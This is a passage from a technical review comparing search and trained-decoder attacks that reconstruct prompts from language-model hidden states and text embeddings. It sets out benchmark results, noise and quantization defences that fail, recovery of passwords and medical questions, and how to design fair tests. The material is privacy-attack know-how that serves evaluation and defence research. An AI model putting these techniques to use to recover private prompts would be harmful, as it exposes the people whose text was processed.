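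The dispute does not concern searches like SIPIT, because SIPIT recovers any prompt from exact states and weights if it runs long enough. Nikolaou and colleagues call it and trained decoders "complementary but not directly comparable", because the decoders they have in mind work from output probabilities. It is still unclear how decoders compare with searches that test few tokens or none, which are the ones researchers have run on long prompts and on models with tens of billions of parameters.

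### Short prompts

Dong and colleagues ran their searches on Llama-2-7B with 479 prompts of at most 63 tokens, taken from a collection of two million instructions. They also ran two existing decoders, logit2text and output2text, on the same prompts. Neither decoder receives hidden states, and output2text takes the model's written replies as input. They then trained their own decoder on the middle-layer states of a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, and tested it on new prompts, averaging 26 tokens, from the same collection.

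The last column of the table is the average F1 over the prompts that a method did not recover exactly. It can be calculated from the other two scores because an exact recovery has an F1 of 100.

| Method | Model | Exact match (%) | F1 | F1 on the failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, layer 2 | Llama-2-7B | 52.6 | 88.2 | 75 |
| Search, layer 8 | Llama-2-7B | 48.2 | 82.6 | 66 |
| Search, layer 16 | Llama-2-7B | 31.7 | 69.1 | 55 |
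| Search, layer 24 | Llama-2-7B | 27.4 | 75.3 | 66 |
| Search, layer 32 (last) | Llama-2-7B | 4.0 | 56.0 | 54 |
| logit2text | Llama-2-7B | 25.4 | 75.2 | 67 |
| output2text | Llama-2-7B | 16.2 | 75.9 | 71 |
| Decoder reading all states, middle layer | Llama-3.1-8B | 61.4 | 96.9 | 92 |

At the middle layer, the decoder exactly recovers almost twice as many prompts as the search does. Each figure has a standard error of about two points, so chance can't explain the gap. Dong and colleagues conclude that the decoder beats their search here, but the comparison is not controlled, because the model and the test prompts both differ.

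Differences in the model or the prompts could matter. On coding prompts, the same search scored between 92 and 95 on Llama-3 and 98.9 on Qwen2.5, a model of similar size. Of these 479 prompts, logit2text recovered 25.4 per cent exactly, while Nazir and colleagues measured 17.0 per cent for it on other prompts from the same collection. The search may also have run with poor settings. For the deeper layers of Llama-2, Dong and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01, a hundred times the rate that worked best on Llama-3. They tried 0.001 at layer 16 without improvement, but give no result for 0.0001 on these prompts.

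The Llama-2 rows compare the methods on identical prompts, although the methods start from different information. At layer 2, the search exactly recovers twice as many prompts as logit2text. At layer 24, the two are level on both measures. At the last layer, logit2text is far ahead, even though the search has more information. The search has every hidden state, including the last one, from which the model computes the probabilities that logit2text reads. The states contain the information needed to recover the prompt, but the search fails because its optimization doesn't reach the right vectors. Logit2text was also trained on instructions from the same collection, so it can fill gaps with likely wording.

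At layer 16, the search scores higher on exact match, 31.7 to 25.4, but logit2text scores higher on F1, 75.2 to 69.1. When the search misses a prompt, it gets only about half of the tokens, whereas the failures of logit2text still share two thirds of their tokens with the original. The decoder that reads all the states comes closest when it fails, with an F1 of 92 on the prompts it gets wrong, or one or two wrong tokens in a typical prompt.

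### Long prompts

Dong and colleagues tested the search on long prompts at layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, using the 25 longest texts in each of two medical sets. With its best settings, it reached an F1 of 97.9 on questions about mental health and 96.7 on general medical questions. On the longest prompt, which had 4,112 tokens, the F1 was 86.9.

Their decoder for long prompts did worse on the mental health questions even after ten passes through its training texts. The result most comparable to the search result comes from a run without any defence in their tests of privacy defences. That run also used layer 16 of Llama-3-8B and the mental health questions, and the decoder scored 88.8, nine points below the search.

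That gap depends on how the search is tuned. On the same questions and layer, the search scored from 78.5 to 97.9 as Dong and colleagues changed its learning rate, distance measure and starting directions, so the decoder's score falls within the search's range. They chose both the search settings and the decoder's limit on training length by comparing recovered texts with the originals, so both scores are somewhat optimistic for an analyst who doesn't have the originals.

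On Llama-3.3-70B the order reverses. The decoder scored 90.8 on the mental health questions and the search 88.3, with standard errors of 0.9 and 5.2. The search's lower average and large standard error probably both come from one prompt. Dong and colleagues show loss curves for four prompts, and on one of them the search diverged and scored 72.9. If the average of 88.3 covers only those four prompts, the other three averaged 93.5, and the standard error would be about 5.1, close to the published value.

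F1 also doesn't show whether a method's errors are stray tokens, like the search's, or missing sentences, like the decoder's. If one method replaces a tenth of a prompt's tokens with wrong ones, precision and recall both fall and F1 is 90. If another leaves out a tenth of the tokens, only recall falls and F1 is about 95. The omission scores higher, even though a reader can often guess the right word from context but can't guess a missing sentence.

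Dong and colleagues also use a 384-token message about a family dispute to show that earlier decoders fail on long prompts. The decoder output2text produced a single question about coping with tension from that message. The example is weak evidence about decoders in general, because output2text reads only the model's replies, and the earlier tests Dong and colleagues list for decoders of this kind stop at 256 tokens.

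### The 88 to 23 result

Qu and colleagues report the largest advantage for search. They inverted activations after 60 layers of Llama-65B for 150 airline reviews and compared their search with two trained decoders. One, by Li and colleagues, was designed to recover a sentence from a text embedding. The other is logit2text, by Morris and colleagues. The figures are percentages.

| Method | Token accuracy | BLEU | Names and other entities recovered in full |
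|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 88.4 | 84.3 | 66.1 |
| Decoder by Li and colleagues | 22.8 | 18.7 | 11.0 |
| logit2text | 14.8 | 12.9 | 6.4 |

Token accuracy favours search because the number of states fixes the length of its output, while a decoder that drops an early word gets no credit for the later words, which are then out of position. But text that was only shifted would still have a high BLEU score, and the decoders' BLEU scores are as low as their token accuracies, so the decoders wrote the wrong text.

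The more serious problem is that both decoders take in one vector or one list of probabilities for the whole text, while the search matches a separate state at every position. Qu and colleagues write that decoders fall behind because they use the activation only when they start to write, so errors build up as the text gets longer. This applies to these two designs, but not to all decoders. The decoder that Dong and colleagues trained attends to every state each time it writes a token, and it scored 88.8 on long medical questions.

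On short texts and states of Llama-3.1-8B, the decoder of Dong and colleagues had an F1 of 97 when given every state, while the adapter of Zhao and colleagues, given only the last state, had a ROUGE-1 of 0.48 (48 on the same scale). The two decoders also differed in their training, but the size of the target probably explains much of the gap that Qu and colleagues found. Qu and colleagues don't describe how they trained the two decoders, including how many texts they used or whether the texts resembled airline reviews, so it's unclear how much the gap would have narrowed with better training.

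The search also had help that a plain search lacks, because some of the candidates it tests are suggestions from a separate language model, Llama-7B. Qu and colleagues counted how often the true token was on each list of candidates:

| Event | Share of tokens (%) |
|---|---|
| The true token is the nearest to the optimized vector | 54.9 |
| It is among the ten nearest | 69.4 |
| It is among the ten suggested by Llama-7B | 30.2 |
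| It is on at least one of the lists | 89.5 |
| The test picks it when it is on a list | 99.2 |

The last two figures multiply to 88.8 per cent, almost exactly the measured token accuracy. Nearly all of the search's errors therefore come from lists that lack the true token, and the test rarely fails. The optimization alone would put the true token on a list 69 per cent of the time, and the language model adds the other 20 points. The search thus gets a substantial part of its accuracy from a prior over English text, although it is usually described as relying only on the fit to the activation. A decoder learns such a prior in training, so a comparison that gives a prior to only one method partly measures the effect of the prior.

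The experiment shows that this search beats two decoders that did not have access to most of the activation. It leaves open whether the search would also beat a decoder that reads the full state sequence.

### Length, depth and the kind of text

The decoder that Dong and colleagues trained on short instructions recovered 61.4 per cent of 26-token prompts exactly, or about 98.2 per cent per token if errors are independent. At that rate, it would recover 19 per cent of 89-token prompts. It recovered 13.0 per cent of a set of general instructions averaging 89 tokens, so length accounts for most of the fall in exact match. Length can't account for the fall in F1 from 96.9 to 65.8, and F1 was higher, at 72.9, on a third set where prompts average 177 tokens. The decoder had not trained on the second or third set, and the wording of the prompts seems to affect F1 more than their length does.

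Longer prompts reduce accuracy less when a search uses the full sequence of states, because each added token brings its own state. In *What Does the Server See?*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran such a search on states from the early layers of ten models in the Qwen3 and Falcon3 families. The search optimizes all input vectors together, then takes the token nearest to each, without testing candidate tokens. It recovered 92.3 to 99.8 per cent of tokens on general questions averaging 36 tokens, and 92.1 to 99.9 per cent on medical questions averaging 112 tokens. No model's score differed by more than 0.4 points between the two sets.

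Fan and colleagues' method is nearly the same as Embedding Recovery, which had an F1 of 88 at layer 2 of Llama-2. They use cosine distance, start from the embeddings of random tokens and take 2,000 steps instead of 50,000. They also use newer models, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped, but it does show that the accuracy of search on early layers varies by ten points or more without any change in the basic idea. Their results also vary with the model, with recall rising from 92 per cent on the smallest Falcon3 model to 99 on the largest.

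Longer prompts can still be harder for a search that commits to one token at a time. Słowikowski and Majewski found that the typical loss during optimization rises with each position in ten-token prompts. They suggest that this is because a longer prefix constrains the search more tightly and small mismatches build up.

Some searches lose much more accuracy with depth than others. Exact match in the searches of Dong and colleagues fell from 52.6 per cent at layer 2 to 4.0 at layer 32. In the search of Qu and colleagues, which tests candidates against the target, token accuracy fell only from 93.2 per cent after 16 layers to 87.5 after 64. Testing candidates probably explains much of the difference, although the models and prompts also differ. Nobody has published accuracy at different depths for a decoder of the same quality. Dong and colleagues tested their decoder only at the middle layer,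 so their results don't show whether a decoder overtakes a search at deeper layers. The last-layer result for logit2text suggests that a decoder might overtake a search that never tests its tokens.

Even among natural English texts, the choice of corpus can change a result more than the choice of method. With identical settings, the search by Słowikowski and Majewski recovered 35 per cent of ten-token web texts exactly but only 10 per cent of Wikipedia sentences. They suspect that Wikipedia's vocabulary and shorter, less formulaic sentences explain the difference. The search by Qu and colleagues had token accuracies between 88 and 92 per cent on airline reviews, medical records and court cases. But it recovered only 66 per cent of the names and other entities in the reviews, compared with 97 per cent in the medical records and 96 per cent in the court cases.

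### Running methods on the same activations

*LLM-Attack Suite* (Politis and Pappas, October 2026) comes closer to a controlled comparison. It runs every attack on the same saved activations, so all attacks work on the same documents, layer and weights. Politis and Pappas used GPT-2 with 256 Wikipedia passages of 32 tokens each, and repeated the test with ten separately fine-tuned copies of the model.

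Their main attack combines a linear map with a small search. The map, fitted on 32 public documents, turns each activation into an approximate token embedding. The search then tests 32 candidate tokens per position against the recorded activations, keeping the two best partial texts at each step. The attack recovered 94.2 per cent of tokens but only 13.7 per cent of whole passages from layer 6 of 12, and 97.4 and 43.1 per cent from layer 3. If errors were independent, these token accuracies would give 15 and 43 per cent of 32-token passages, so the few wrong tokens must be spread thinly across the passages, spoiling most of them.

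In a separate test with a similar set-up, the linear map alone recovered 63.3 per cent of tokens from Wikipedia text at layer 6. The search therefore adds roughly 30 percentage points, although the two tests used different documents and training conditions. A linear map is also about the weakest decoder one could train, so this comparison gives little evidence of how a large decoder would perform.

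In the same experiments, with the target models and documents fixed, the share of passages recovered exactly at layer 6 ranged from 1.7 to 58.6 per cent, depending on what the attacker observed, which weights it had and how much effort it put in. A paper could describe either the weakest or the strongest of these attackers as "the inversion attack on GPT-2".

### A fair test

Politis and Pappas describe an evaluation by eight components: the target model, the attacker's position, what the attacker observes, what the attacker knows, the attacker's budget, the texts, the measure, and the controls. A comparison is clean when only the attack differs. The table lists the conditions their scheme gives for search and decoder, and its last column shows how much each condition has changed published results.

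| Hold fixed | How | Effect when it varies |
|---|---|---|
| Model, layer and precision | Save the activations once and replay them to both methods | Search F1 on coding prompts: 92 to 95 on Llama-3, 98.9 on Qwen2.5 |
| Part of the activation | Give both the full state sequence, and use a decoder that attends to all of it | Decoder F1 of 97 with all states, about 48 with one |
| Prompts | New prompts, the same for both, cut to set lengths | Search exact match: 35 per cent on web text, 10 on Wikipedia |
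| Tuning | Choose settings for both on separate prompts | Search F1 of 78.5 to 97.9 on the same questions |
| Language prior | Give the search suggestions from a language model in one run and not in another | True token on a candidate list: 89.5 per cent with suggestions, 69.4 without |
| Budget | Run the search at several budgets and report each | Search exact match: 14 to 84 per cent as steps rise from 250 to 2,000 |
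| Measure | Report exact match, F1 and recovered names together | Opposite rankings at layer 16 of Llama-2 |

The published tests vary text length and subject matter together. Cutting the same texts to 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 tokens would separate the two effects. Running both methods on the same texts at early, middle and late layers would isolate the effect of depth. This would require training a separate decoder for each layer, which may be why the published curves for depth cover only searches.

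A decoder's accuracy depends partly on chance in training, so testing a single decoder is not enough. Politis and Pappas resample both the documents and the trained models when they compute uncertainty, and the same procedure would suit several decoders trained from different random starting weights. With 500 prompts, an exact-match rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. Scoring both methods on the same prompts and comparing them prompt by prompt usually reduces the uncertainty about the difference, because a prompt that is hard for one method is often hard for the other. Politis and Pappas also set a threshold in advance of two percentage points of token accuracy for a gain to count, which keeps a team from picking the most favourable comparison afterwards.

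Two controls would help interpret the scores. A decoder trained on mismatched pairs of text and activation shows how much of a text it can guess without information from the activation, as Zhao and colleagues found. An exhaustive search over the vocabulary shows whether the saved activations match the weights, since with exact states it should recover every prompt. If it doesn't, something is wrong with the set-up, and the decoder's score should not be taken as evidence that it beats search.

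The computing budget is the hardest condition to equalize. Politis and Pappas gave two of their attacks the same number of candidates and the same number of partial texts to keep, but point out that this still doesn't match total computation. For a search and a decoder, it is unclear even what unit of computation to compare, because most of the decoder's computation happens in training, before it receives any prompts. The choice of a single budget also determines the result, because the search recovers every prompt with enough tests per token and is less accurate than a reasonable decoder with too few. A fair test would therefore plot the search's accuracy against its computation per prompt, mark the decoder's accuracy as a horizontal line, and report where the two cross for each length and layer.

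## Activations unlike the training data

A decoder's scores on ordinary prompts depend on how closely its training texts resemble them. A target activation can be unfamiliar for several reasons. Its text may come from a domain that the training texts barely cover, such as code, or may be something other than natural language, such as a password. The target may contain noise or come from a model with slightly different weights. It may also be the result of steering, averaging or editing activations, so that no text produces it. Unfamiliar text mainly hurts decoders, while noise and changed weights mainly hurt searches. If no text produces the target, neither method can give a right answer, but a search gives clearer evidence that something is wrong.

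### Text from another domain

Dong and colleagues trained their decoder only on general instructions, then tested both methods on mental health questions and coding problems. With Llama-3.1-8B, the decoder came close to the search on the mental health questions but produced no meaningful text for the coding problems. It did better with Llama-3.3-70B, although a large gap between the two subjects remained.

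| Method | Model | Mental health, F1 | Coding, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Llama-3-8B | 97.9 | 92 to 95 |
| Decoder | Llama-3.3-70B | 90.8 | 60.4 |

The models differ, and the search's range covers two sets of coding problems while the decoder's figure covers one. Even so, the search loses three to six points between mental health and code, while the decoder loses thirty. The decoder's coding texts scored 94 out of 100 for similarity of meaning, close to the 98 for mental health, but their BLEU score was 21, compared with 79 for mental health. The decoder mostly kept what a problem was about but lost its wording, which is little use to someone trying to recover a program.

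One failure involved a request for a database query, followed by a table. The decoder wrote out the request but filled the table with markers for unknown tokens. Dong and colleagues conclude that the training texts must cover every token in the target. The decoder's vocabulary may also contribute to the failure. T5's vocabulary has no curly braces, for example, so a T5 decoder could not print one even after training on code. If the target texts are expected to include code, the generator's vocabulary should cover it.

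A search isn't trained on any texts, but its accuracy still varies with the subject. On the coding problems, its extra errors fell in the English descriptions, not the main code. Accuracy also varies with the target model. On one set of coding problems, the search exactly recovered 64 per cent of prompts from Qwen2.5-Coder but 13 per cent from the general-purpose Qwen2.5. F1 was about 99 for both, so the difference came from a few tokens per prompt. Dong and colleagues suggest that a model's knowledge of a subject affects how easily a search can invert its states.

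Researchers have tested more domains with vec2text, Morris and colleagues' system for text embeddings. Its decoder writes a first guess, and a second trained model repeatedly corrects the guess by comparing its embedding with the target. In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) reran the published system, whose decoder had been trained on web passages, on 200 texts from each of several collections.

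| Texts | Average tokens | BLEU | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from Quora | 16 | 95.1 | 98.5 |
| Web passages, as in training | 72 | 58.1 | 84.9 |
| Climate-Fever | 73 | 54.8 | 80.5 |
| Natural Questions | 95 | 14.7 | 53.0 |
| SciFact | 127 | 9.1 | 43.8 |
| TREC-News | 128 | 7.9 | 36.4 |

The scores fall with length, but length alone can't explain the bottom rows, because in a separate test on web passages this inverter did best at about 128 tokens, the length it had trained on. The domain therefore seems to matter little for short texts and a great deal for long ones. We would expect this if a decoder can extract only a limited amount of information from one vector, because it must then fill in more of a long text from its prior. Seputis and colleagues got lower scores than the original paper on several collections, and they suspect that the original evaluation used other versions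 of the model and samples as small as 90 texts.

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, reduced the effect of length by using only texts of 60 to 80 characters. They trained vec2text on 8.8 million web passages for each of three embedding models and tested it on 800 texts of each kind. The table shows the percentage of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization.

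| Texts | GTR-base | OpenAI | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8 | 47.4 | 31.6 |
| General instructions | 11.1 | 24.5 | 18.5 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1 | 19.8 | 12.6 |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0 | 14.4 | 9.9 |
| Short code | 6.0 | 9.8 | 7.0 |

Code is the hardest for all three, as it was for the decoder of Dong and colleagues, but it also tends to split into more tokens than prose of the same length. The test doesn't measure how much recovery worsens outside the training domain, because none of the five kinds of text comes from the training passages, which leaves no familiar text for comparison. The health-related instructions do best, possibly because many follow a pattern such as "What are the symptoms of". The paraphrases come closest to a controlled comparison. A language model reworded each general instruction while keeping its meaning, and exact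 recovery fell by three to six points. A decoder that favours common phrasings would produce such a drop, although Elaasar and Lopes point out that the pairing doesn't isolate the cause.

### Unnatural text

A decoder's prior helps it recover typical text but makes unusual text harder to recover. Suppose the prior probability is one in a million for the true next token and one in ten for a common word. The decoder will rank the common word higher unless the activation favours the true token by more than 100,000 to 1, and decoders read activations too imprecisely to provide evidence that strong reliably. A search that tests tokens against the activation doesn't weigh the evidence against a prior. SIPIT, for example, recovered random sequences as reliably as sentences.

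The clearest experiment on random text uses output scores, not hidden states. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) tested their SODA search on a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They used prompts of one to ten tokens and ran the search with and without a fluency penalty, which acts as a prior by favouring prompts to which the model assigns high probability. The table shows the percentage of exact matches.

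| Prompts | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 79.5 | 75.3 |
| Reddit comments | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Children's stories | 95.7 | 98.1 |

The prior helps on text like the model's training data and hurts on random tokens. Its effect is at most four points because the search still has to match the output scores. Even without the prior, the search does better on natural text than on random tokens. Skapars and colleagues speculate that the output scores retain more information about the kind of text the model has learned.

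They also trained a T5 decoder for this task, and it recovered only 3.9 per cent of the random prompts. The decoder trained on random prompts too, so a preference for fluent text can't explain this. A shortage of examples is a more likely cause. The 360,000 training prompts contained about two million tokens, so each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary appeared about 40 times, spread over ten positions. The decoder had to learn each token's effect from those few examples, without grammar to help. The search needs no training examples because it runs the language model directly.

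Skapars and colleagues didn't test how well a decoder trained on ordinary text recovers random prompts, but earlier figures suggest it would do poorly. Zhao and colleagues' decoder, trained on Wikipedia passages, got about 40 bits from a single state, out of the 71 it needed for a typical 16-token passage. Sixteen random tokens from Llama's vocabulary contain about 272 bits, so even if the decoder still extracted 40, it would be about 230 bits short.

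Search has limits on random text too. With the same number of steps, SODA exactly recovered 98.5 per cent of random five-token prompts from the small story model but only 42.4 per cent from Qwen2.5-3B, a modern model with a vocabulary three times as large. SODA never reported a wrong prompt as a match in these tests, because it accepts a prompt only if the scores agree.

Passwords fall between natural and random text. Seputis and colleagues ran vec2text on 1,000 leaked passwords from each of three strength classes. One inverter, trained on embeddings from an OpenAI model, recovered 36 per cent of the easy passwords, 22 per cent of the medium ones and 4 per cent of the hard ones. A second, trained on a smaller collection with a different embedding model, recovered none. Easy passwords often consist of a name or word and a few digits, so what an inverter learns from web text helps somewhat.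 Hard passwords are less like ordinary text and also longer, averaging 11 tokens against 3.5 for easy ones, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of length from that of unfamiliarity.

Testing only natural and fully random text leaves out everything in between. In *Language Model Inversion through End-to-End Differentiation*, Denamganaï and Subr (2026) argue that tests on fluent text are a poor guide to how an inverter will perform in use, and they generate texts that range from fluent to strange. At each step, they rank all tokens by the language model's predicted probability and take one near a chosen rank k. A k of 1 gives fluent text, and a higher k gives stranger text. They use these texts as target outputs, but the same procedure could generate prompts. Running a decoder and a search on prompts with rising k would show how strange a text has to be before search is the better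 choice.

### Noise in the states

Noise reverses the ranking in Dong and colleagues' experiments. They tried to protect middle-layer states of Llama-3-8B against their decoder by disturbing the model in several ways. They measured the damage with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which the undisturbed model scored 65 per cent and guessing gives 25.

| Disturbance | Model's exam score (%) | Decoder |
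|---|---|---|
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 62 | F1 of 88.6, against 88.8 without rounding |
| Small noise on the input embeddings (standard deviation 0.01) | Below 40 | Almost unaffected |
| Larger noise on the input embeddings (0.05 and 0.1) | About 25 | Fails |
| At least 70 per cent of state entries set to zero | About 25 | Similarity of meaning still above 70 |
| Mild Laplace noise on the states | Slightly lower | As good as before |

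The decoder failed only when the noise had already made the model useless. The similarity of 70 for zeroed entries could still mean very poor recovery. On coding problems, decoder outputs with a similarity of 75 to 77 had an F1 of only 28.

Token Basis Selection, the search that Dong and colleagues designed for deep layers, recovered nothing meaningful even at the lowest level of Laplace noise they tried. By the usual formula, that noise has a standard deviation of about 0.11 to 0.28 per entry, depending on a clipping limit. The search by Qu and colleagues still got 79.5 per cent of tokens right when the noise had a standard deviation of 1. The models and layers differ, so the noise levels aren't strictly comparable, but some searches clearly tolerate noise much better than others.

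The difference probably lies in how they choose tokens. Let v be the true token's embedding, δ the noise on its state, and J the Jacobian of the layers in between. An optimizer that fits the noisy state perfectly ends at a vector $\hat v$ that satisfies approximately

$$\hat v - v \approx J^{-1}\delta$$

When layers shrink a difference between inputs, inverting them enlarges noise in the same direction. Suppose a layer keeps the first coordinate of a vector and shrinks the second to a tenth, and the vocabulary has two tokens with embeddings (0, 0) and (1, 1). The true token is (0, 0), and noise changes its state after the layer from (0, 0) to (0, 0.2). The optimized input vector is then (0, 2), which is closer to the wrong token's embedding, at a distance of 1.4, than to the right one's, at 2. Running both tokens through the layer and comparing their states with the noisy one identifies the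 right token, whose state is 0.2 away, compared with 1.0 for the wrong token.

Token Basis Selection chooses the nearest embedding, while the search by Qu and colleagues compares states. Choosing the nearest state also usually works when random noise is well above the noise margin, where a fixed tolerance like SIPIT's would reject the true token.

A decoder doesn't have to reproduce the noise. Its projection adds up thousands of entries, so independent errors partly cancel, and its prior can correct a doubtful word. This tolerance depends on the input containing more information than the decoder needs. Dong and colleagues' decoder receives one state per token, whereas vec2text has a single vector for the whole text. When Seputis and colleagues rounded the entries of the embeddings to 8 bits, BLEU fell from 59 to 19 on one collection and from 36 to 27 on another, although the embeddings still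 worked as well for finding documents. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per entry also largely defeated the attack. If the embeddings have length 1 and 768 entries, the noise vector has a length of about 0.28, more than a quarter of the embedding's own length. The exact wording of a long text is probably encoded only in small differences between embeddings, which rounding and noise erase first.

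### A slightly different model

An analyst may have the weights of a related model but not those of the model that produced the states. Dong and colleagues tested this case with Llama-3-8B as the analyst's model and two targets derived from it. The targets were Llama-3.1, which Meta had trained further for more languages and longer texts, and a version of Llama-3-8B that other developers had fine-tuned on medical instructions. They ran the search through either the unchanged Llama-3 or a copy they had trained to imitate the target's states, using three passes over general instructions. They tested the decoder, a T5 model trained on states from Llama-3.1, on states from Llama-3.

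| Method | States come from | Mental health, F1 | Coding, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search through Llama-3 | Medical Llama-3 | 32.1 | 18.6 |
| Search through the imitation | Medical Llama-3 | 43.4 | 29.6 |
| Search through Llama-3 | Llama-3.1 | 27.5 | 15.6 |
| Search through the imitation | Llama-3.1 | 30.8 | 16.7 |
| Decoder trained on Llama-3.1 | Llama-3 | 78.6 | 40.6 |

With the exact weights, similar search settings gave an F1 of 90.6 on the mental health questions, so changing the model at least halved the search's score. The decoder lost little, scoring 78.6 compared with the 81.6 that Dong and colleagues report for it on medium-length prompts from the model it trained on.

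The two tests used different altered models, so the best search score of 43.4 and the decoder's 78.6 are not directly comparable. The last two rows are the closest match, since they involve the same pair of models in opposite directions. In those rows, the decoder leads by 48 points on mental health and 24 on code. The search ran on the 25 longest prompts of each set and the decoder on the 100 longest, which may exaggerate the lead somewhat but can't account for it.

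A search relies on its weights turning the true text into the target state. If they don't, the difference between the two models acts on the search like noise, and the equation above applies to it. The error is systematic because the same change in weights affects every state, so its direction may not be random and it can favour particular wrong tokens. The analyst's embedding table may also differ from the target's, and then even a well-optimized vector can land nearest the wrong token. A decoder relies only on similar states coming from similar texts, which remains roughly true after moderate further training.

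Unlike a plain search, a search through an imitation depends on training texts, so it may fail on new subjects for the same reason as a decoder. The imitation learned from general instructions, and it improved the search by eleven points on the medical model's mental health prompts. On Llama-3.1 activations, the gains of three points and one point are within the margin of error.

If an analyst has the original weights and knows that the target model adds LoRA corrections to them, they should probably first try fitting the corrections during the search, as Qu and colleagues did, and use a decoder only if that fails.

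### Vectors that no text produces

Steering adds a chosen vector to a model's states while it runs, usually to change its behaviour. Researchers also average the states of many texts, or set some entries of a state to zero to see what those entries do. There are finitely many prompts up to any given length, so their states are isolated points in a space of thousands of dimensions, and a vector made in one of these ways will almost never exactly match any of them. The following argument is based on how searches and decoders work, not on experimental results.

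The toy model from the first section shows the problem. The prompt a, b ends in the state (0.5, 1), and the prompt b, c ends in (1, 1.5). Their average is (0.75, 1.25), which no two-token prompt produces. The closest prompts are the two original ones and c, b, which starts with a different token from either of them. All three are at a distance of 0.35, so a complete search would return whichever one its tie-breaking rule picks.

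The residual, which is the distance between the target and the recovered text's state, would show that the answer is not exact. In the toy model, all states are at least 0.5 apart, so the noise margin is 0.25, and a residual of 0.35 exceeds it. An analyst has to measure the residual after choosing tokens, because a search over continuous vectors may fit the target almost perfectly with vectors that don't belong to any token.

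With a full state sequence, the residuals can also show where a change begins. Suppose someone adds a steering vector to every state from the tenth token on. A search that tests tokens one at a time recovers the first nine exactly, then finds that no token fits. With a single state there is only one residual, and a large one could mean either that no text produces the vector or that the search failed to find the text that does. If the same search usually reaches a residual near zero on known prompts of similar length, a large one on the target suggests that no text produces it.

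A decoder's probabilities add up to 1 over all possible texts, so it writes something even when no text fits, unless its builder added an output for that case. Given a steered state, it may write the text of the original state if the steering was weak, or fluent text on another subject if the steering was strong. A decoder's tolerance to noise can thus hide an edit. The re-encoding check would reveal the mismatch, but a decoder's texts usually leave a residual even for ordinary prompts, so a large residual is only informative when compared with the residuals for known texts.

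### Checking whether a target is familiar

An analyst who has the weights, a decoder and some known texts can check a new target in four steps:

1. **Compare the models.** Send a few known prompts through the system that produces the targets, and compare the recorded states with those of the analyst's own model. The distance between them combines noise and any difference in weights. If it is near zero, a search that tests tokens is safe. If it exceeds half the smallest distance between candidate states, a fixed tolerance is not, and the search should pick the nearest candidate.
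2. **Compare the state with familiar ones.** Train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, on states of the decoder's training texts. It rebuilds familiar states well and unfamiliar ones badly. Flag a target if its error is higher than for 99 per cent of texts that are similar but were not in the training set.
3. **Decode and re-encode.** Compare the residual with the residuals for the same held-out texts.
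4. **Search if either result is unusual.** Run a search that tests tokens, and look at the residual at each position.

Dong and colleagues used autoencoders to find out which open model had produced a set of states. They trained one on Llama-3's states for 500 general instructions, then tried it on 201 models derived from Llama-3 and 13 unrelated ones. Most of the derived models had clearly lower errors than the unrelated ones. With one autoencoder for each of three model families, they could identify the family almost perfectly. They did not test extending the method to detect unfamiliar text. A low error also doesn't mean that the weights match closely enough for a search, because the method is meant to group a fine-tuned model with its base.

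For a full state sequence, the pattern of residuals from the fourth step helps to identify the cause:

| Residuals after testing tokens | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Near zero at every position | The text is right, however strange it looks |
| Small and similar at every position | Noise or slightly different weights |
| Near zero, then large from one position on | Someone steered or edited the later states |
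| Large at every position | Wrong layer or model, or steering of the whole sequence |

A target flagged in the second step should be searched rather than discarded, because it may be ordinary. If one target in a hundred is unfamiliar and the test catches all of them, a threshold that passes 99 per cent of ordinary targets still flags about as many ordinary targets as unfamiliar ones.

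## When the target is a single direction

Steered and averaged states lie fairly close to the states of real texts, but a single direction usually does not. It also has no original text to recover, so the analyst wants texts that show what the direction represents.

Such a direction can come from a probe, a steering vector or a sparse autoencoder. A probe's weights form a direction that separates states with some property from states without it. A steering vector is often the average state of texts that have a quality minus the average state of texts that lack it. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of features and rebuilds each hidden state from a few of them. Each feature has an encoder direction, which measures how strongly a state contains the feature, and a decoder direction, which the autoencoder adds to the rebuilt state when the feature is present. To find texts that activate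 a feature, an analyst should use the encoder direction.

### Projection instead of distance

The two kinds of target lead to different objectives:

$$\text{hidden state } h:\;\; \min_{x}\; \lVert h_\ell(x) - h \rVert^2 \qquad\quad \text{direction } v:\;\; \max_{x}\; h_\ell(x)\cdot v$$

The vector v has length 1, so the dot product is the projection, which measures how far the state extends along v. The distance depends on every entry of the state, while the projection is a single number. In a model with 4,096 entries per state, a state can change in 4,095 independent ways without changing its projection. Texts with nothing else in common can therefore have equally high projections.

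An analyst could instead give the direction a length c and look for the text whose state is nearest to cv. Expanding the squared distance shows that this is a different problem:

$$\lVert h_\ell(x) - c\,v \rVert^2 = \lVert h_\ell(x) \rVert^2 - 2c\; h_\ell(x)\cdot v + c^2$$

The middle term rewards a large projection, but the first penalizes long states, whatever makes them long. Suppose that states have two entries, that v = (1, 0) points towards anger, and that the second entry records how legal a text sounds. With invented numbers and c = 2, three texts might score as follows:

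| Text | State | Projection | Distance from (2, 0) | Cosine with v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I want my money back! | (2, 0.5) | 2 | 0.5 | 0.97 |
| The plaintiff, outraged, demands damages. | (4, 6) | 4 | 6.3 | 0.55 |
| Ugh. | (1, 0.1) | 1 | 1.0 | 0.995 |

The plaintiff's text has the largest projection but lies furthest from the scaled direction, because it is even more legal than angry. Cosine similarity ignores the activation's length, so it ranks the faint "Ugh" first. The ranking by distance also depends on c. At c = 20, the plaintiff's text is closer than the demand for money (17.1 versus 18.0), which reverses their order. As c grows, ranking by distance approaches ranking by projection.

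A sparse autoencoder feature activates when the projection plus a constant passes a threshold, so projection is the natural score for it. Cosine similarity is useful when states with large norms would otherwise score highest for every direction.

### Searching with a fluency penalty

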